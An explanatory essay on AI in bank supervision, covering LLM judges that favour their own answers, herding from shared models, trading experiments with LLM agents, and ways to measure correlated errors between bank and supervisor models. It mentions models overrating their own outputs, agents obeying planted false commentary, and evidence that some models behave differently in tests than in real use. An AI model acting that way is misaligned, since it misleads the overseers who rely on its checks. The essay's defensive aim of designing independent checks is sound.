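Language models also tend to rate their own writing too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model acting as a judge ranked its own answers higher than a panel of other models ranked them. Because the judge and the panel ranked the same answers, a judge doesn't look biased merely for having written the best one.

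The judges seem to favour text that resembles what they would write, whether or not they know where it came from. Hiding the author's identity did almost nothing to prevent this bias, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that found the preference can extend to models of the same family. It also cites a warning that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality. Kim and colleagues identify one way the preference arises. A judge model accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own provider.

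Suppose a rule requires a bank to show how it would raise cash if it lost both market funding and its parent company's support. The bank's model misinterprets the rule as requiring a plan for either event, and drafts a polished section about the loss of market funding alone. The supervisor uses the same model, which makes the same mistake and rates the section as complete. The bank has not deceived anyone, and its staff may have checked the draft with the same model.

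Even without a shared misreading, the preference could make supervision unfair. If a supervisor uses a model to score 40 plans and inspects the ten banks with the lowest scores, a bank that writes its own plan may get an inspection it would have avoided by drafting it with the supervisor's model. Asking the model to quote relevant passages instead of giving a score would leave less room for this bias, although a misreading could still affect which passages it quotes.

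The published tests used medical answers and exam questions, so the size of the effect on bank documents is unknown. A supervisor could measure it with little effort by having several models rewrite the same 20 plans without changing their substance. Staff would confirm that the content was unchanged, and then the supervisor would check whether its tool scored the versions differently.

### Why similar models might cause herding

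Monoculture, where many users rely on the same algorithm, can make society worse off even when that algorithm is better for each user than the alternatives. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2021, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, firms compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm has a reason to switch to the more accurate algorithm, but once they all use it, they lose the benefit of separate opinions, and their hires can be worse overall.

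Unlike a one-time hiring decision, a trade changes the prices that everyone else sees. Suppose 100 banks judge whether a bond is safe. If each relies on its own analysts, who are independently wrong 10% of the time, about ten banks misjudge a typical bond, and more than 20 almost never do. If they all follow one model that is wrong 5% of the time, the average number of mistakes is halved, but all 100 banks misjudge one bond in 20. When they wrongly judge a bond safe, they all buy it, then all try to sell it at once when the mistake becomes clear.

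In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann say they expect AI to make such episodes faster as well as more common. They argue that banks buy systems from the same few suppliers, which train them on overlapping data and often update them at similar times. The systems also monitor the market for signs of what others are doing. When a shock hits and banks switch from seeking profit to trying to survive, one system's sale can strengthen the signal for another to sell. They expect calmer markets on ordinary days but more extreme moves under stress, with crises that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours.

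Supervisors could add to the pressure to sell. Suppose 40 banks in several countries each hold €2 billion of the same property bonds. Their supervisors use similar early-warning models, which all flag the bonds in the same week, and each supervisor tells its banks to sell a quarter of their holdings within a month, or €20 billion in total. If buyers normally absorb €5 billion a month, prices fall, the banks report losses, and the models raise further alerts.

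Supervisors know that common capital rules send many banks the same signal. If several authorities use similar models, however, they could reach the same conclusion, wrongly believe they had done so independently, and become more confident than the evidence justifies. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that authorities that adopt the private sector's AI "inherit the same blind spots", and that AI is least reliable in rare crises, when it matters most.

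The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists correlated market behaviour as one of the main vulnerabilities that AI could worsen, but its 2025 survey found that few authorities collected data on it. Some of those that did only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, also covers herding from common models and infrastructure, according to a response from EthicAI, an AI assurance company.

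The Bank of England has gone further by planning tests. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that they would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied. In her June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

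### The experiment in which AI agents herded less than people

The best-known contrary evidence is *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), first released in 2025. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a trading experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. They replaced the people with four language models, including two versions of Claude, and averaged the results.

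The traders buy and sell an asset whose price starts at 50. In the simpler version of the experiment, its true value is either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for a high value or blue for a low one, that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and everyone's earlier trades. Before seeing their signal, they state what they would do if it were white and if it were blue.

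In this experiment, a trader who would buy after a white signal and sell after a blue one is using their private signal. A trader herds if they would make the same trade after either signal and that trade follows the majority. In the simpler version, herding is never profitable because the price already reflects the information from earlier trades.

In the other version, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value. Informed traders know when it has, but the market maker who sets the price does not. The price therefore responds too slowly when informed traders buy or sell, so following the crowd can be profitable.

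| Share of decisions | People, change certain | AI, change certain | People, change uncertain | AI, change uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Did not trade, whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

(The table leaves out some decisions, such as trading after only one of the signals.)

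The AI agents never herded, but people rarely did either, so the difference is only five or six percentage points. The models' reasons show that they often ignored the other traders. In one round, earlier traders had mostly bought and the price had reached 62. A Claude model valued the asset at 30 on the basis of a blue signal and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the expected value was 83 even after a blue signal, so the model should have bought.

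A bank using such agents would want to correct this mistake. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decisions, the agents herded in 47% of their decisions in the uncertain version. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15, partly because they had more opportunities to profit from herding. The original result may therefore better describe how untuned models trade than how firms would use them.

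The agents were also sensitive to wording. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the rate fell to 51%, and a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as selling on good news.

Liu's discussion of the study in *AI and Financial Stability* raises a more basic difficulty. Nearly all the information available to an AI agent is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal in a real market. In the experiment, agents that rely on their own signals often make different trades because the signals differ. If they all read the same news, relying on their own signals could lead them to make the same trade. Hansen and Lee study only imitation, not this kind of monoculture, so their result does not contradict Danielsson's main argument.

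Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009 and that real investors may combine AI with their own judgement. He still accepts the main finding that AI agents herded less than people in these experiments.

### What other market experiments found

Ross and colleagues tested the case of common information by simulating a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. The models all recognised when the asset was mispriced, so their agreement made this simulated market work better. The more of them took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

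Every agent then received the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time.

The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Ross and colleagues did not give the same instructions to people, who might have followed them too. The result is best read as a warning about what happens when everyone trusts the same corrupted source.

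In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. When the fund could survive even if everyone left, all the models stayed. When its survival depended on what other investors did, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different predictions about the others, and some withdrew while others stayed.

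Anand and colleagues then gave each language-model agent slightly different private information about the fund. This made the agents' decisions more alike, because each now had a reason to choose one belief over another. Giving agents different data therefore does not reliably prevent them from acting together.

Q-learning agents, a simpler kind of AI that learns by trial and error, behaved much worse and all withdrew even from sound funds. Withdrawing always brought a small, certain return, while staying sometimes brought nothing, and each bad experience made the agents less likely to stay. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Trading firms commonly use reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, so supervisors who monitor only language models could miss an important source of runs.

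*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, also found mixed results. In one simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles. In another, similar prompts led to similar trades. None of the surveyed studies measured herding by AI agents in live trading, although standard measures of herding exist.

### From a shared supplier to a shared decision

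The argument that shared AI suppliers will cause shared failures has some weak steps. Many banks and authorities use the same suppliers, but they may use different models or versions, and their most important tools may not use a language model at all.

The same model doesn't always give the same answer, as the BIS found in repeated runs on bond prospectuses. Changing the prompt can change answers much more, as swapping the colours did in Hansen and Lee's experiment.

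A supervisor also has data that individual banks lack. A bank's model may reasonably rate the bank's €2 billion of property bonds as safe. Only the supervisor's data show that 39 other banks hold the same bonds. The same model could therefore reach a different conclusion for the supervisor, provided the supervisor uses it to analyse the banks as a group and not just to reread each bank's own report.

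Firms whose models give the same answer may still make different decisions. If every firm's model shows that a bond has become riskier, a bank that is short of capital may sell it, while a pension fund that can wait 20 years may buy it at the lower price. This variety helps to keep markets stable in normal times, but it shrinks in a crisis, when many firms need cash at once. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that matching answers lead to matching decisions is therefore strongest in a crisis, which is also when herding worries them most.

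The comparison with people is the least examined step in the argument. Danielsson considers humans more varied and therefore more stabilising, and the professionals in the trading experiment made more varied decisions than the AI agents. But bankers and supervisors often have similar training, read the same credit ratings and move between jobs in banking and supervision. Before 2008, many banks, rating agencies and supervisors underestimated the risk of securities backed by US mortgages. In August 2007, long before language models existed, investment funds with similar trading strategies suffered heavy losses as they sold the same shares.

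The useful question is therefore whether a supervisor's model shares more of the bank's errors than a human supervisor would. None of these studies measured that. They tested models on exam questions, forecasts and simulated markets rather than examining a real bank and its supervisor using the same model.

### Choosing a deliberately different model

A supervisor can probably reduce shared errors a little by using a different AI supplier from the firms it oversees. In the larger of their two question datasets, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. In the smaller dataset, the difference was only two points.

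Ross and colleagues compared how seven models traded and found that sharing a provider had no significant effect on how similarly they behaved. Two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. Their sample was small, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is consistent with their result, reporting little diversity to exploit among models from 20 providers.

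Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging across any number of models could remove only about half of the variation in the models' trades that mispricing did not explain, because the rest was common to all of them.

Supervisors looking for gaps can still benefit from using several models if they investigate anything that any model flags, instead of requiring a majority. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, even though the majority vote did poorly. Supervisors would miss fewer problems this way but would have to read more false alerts.

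A different kind of check may be more valuable than another language model. If two checks have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

joint miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A much less accurate tool can be a better second check if its misses are less correlated with those of the bank's model. Suppose the bank's model misses 10% of gaps. If the supervisor uses the same model and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.68, both miss the same 7.1% of gaps. If the supervisor instead uses a simple checklist that misses 30% of gaps, but r is only 0.1, both miss the same 4.4%.

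Running the checklist alongside the supervisor's model would be safer than replacing the model, because the checklist alone would miss 30% of the gaps that a bank deliberately hides. The supervisor would also have to test the assumption that the correlation is low.

### Measuring shared errors

Planted test cases are the most direct way to measure r. Suppose a supervisor inserts 200 known faults into old recovery plans, and runs both its own model and the bank's on them:

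| | Supervisor's model finds the fault | Supervisor's model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank's model finds it** | 171 | 9 |
| **Bank's model misses it** | 9 | 11 |

Each model misses 20 faults, or 10%, and both miss 11, or 5.5%, so r is 0.5. Testing only the supervisor's model would have revealed the 10% miss rate but not the overlap. The estimate is rough because there are only 11 shared misses, so the supervisor would want to repeat the test with more faults. The new test should also include some quite different models, to help distinguish shared errors from faults that are hard for any model to find.

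Supervisors can only plant faults they have thought of, so this method reveals little about risks nobody has recognised. Having people read a sample without AI can uncover some of those risks. The supervisor then compares the readers' findings with both models' results, so it needs to ask the bank for a record of what its model flagged.

Such a sample has to be fairly large. Among 200 real issues, the expected number missed by both models is about 11 if r is 0.5 and two if their errors are independent, so the difference would usually be visible. Among 20 issues, the expected numbers are about one and zero, and chance could easily reverse them. Finding 200 issues took two readers 200 working days in the earlier recovery-plan example, so small authorities may need to pool their results.

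### Testing the whole market

Testing a single model cannot show whether many firms will sell at once. The Bank of England's 2024 system-wide exercise let participants change their strategies as a crisis developed, so it could show how their reactions affected one another. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest building on it by connecting supervisors' AI directly to firms' AI, so that a supervisor can ask how a bank's system would respond to a shock.

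The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a first step towards testing such behaviour. The BIS, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated market to compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with managers run by language models. They aim to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike, and the project was still under way in June 2026. It would be most informative if the researchers varied the model, the instructions and the data separately, because giving every manager the same three would largely build in the herding that the simulation is meant to investigate.

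Models that do well in an exercise could still behave badly in a crisis. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. She and Anand and colleagues therefore also consider safeguards such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. These work whether people or machines cause the sell-off, and they don't require anyone to know how similar the models are. But they can stop investors who need cash from selling, and investors who expect a pause may rush to sell before it begins.

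Supervisors can more easily reduce their own contribution to herding. When an authority warns others about a risk, it can say which model and data produced the warning, so that recipients do not mistake five alerts from one model for five independent assessments. Authorities can also ask banks how they would reduce an exposure, then add up the planned sales before telling any bank to sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities in several countries consider building a single AI engine, for example to monitor money laundering or financial stability. They suggest training it with federated learning, a technique tested in Project Aurora. A joint engine could learn from far more cases than one authority has, but it would give every member the same blind spots. Members would therefore have even more reason to keep a second check that works differently.
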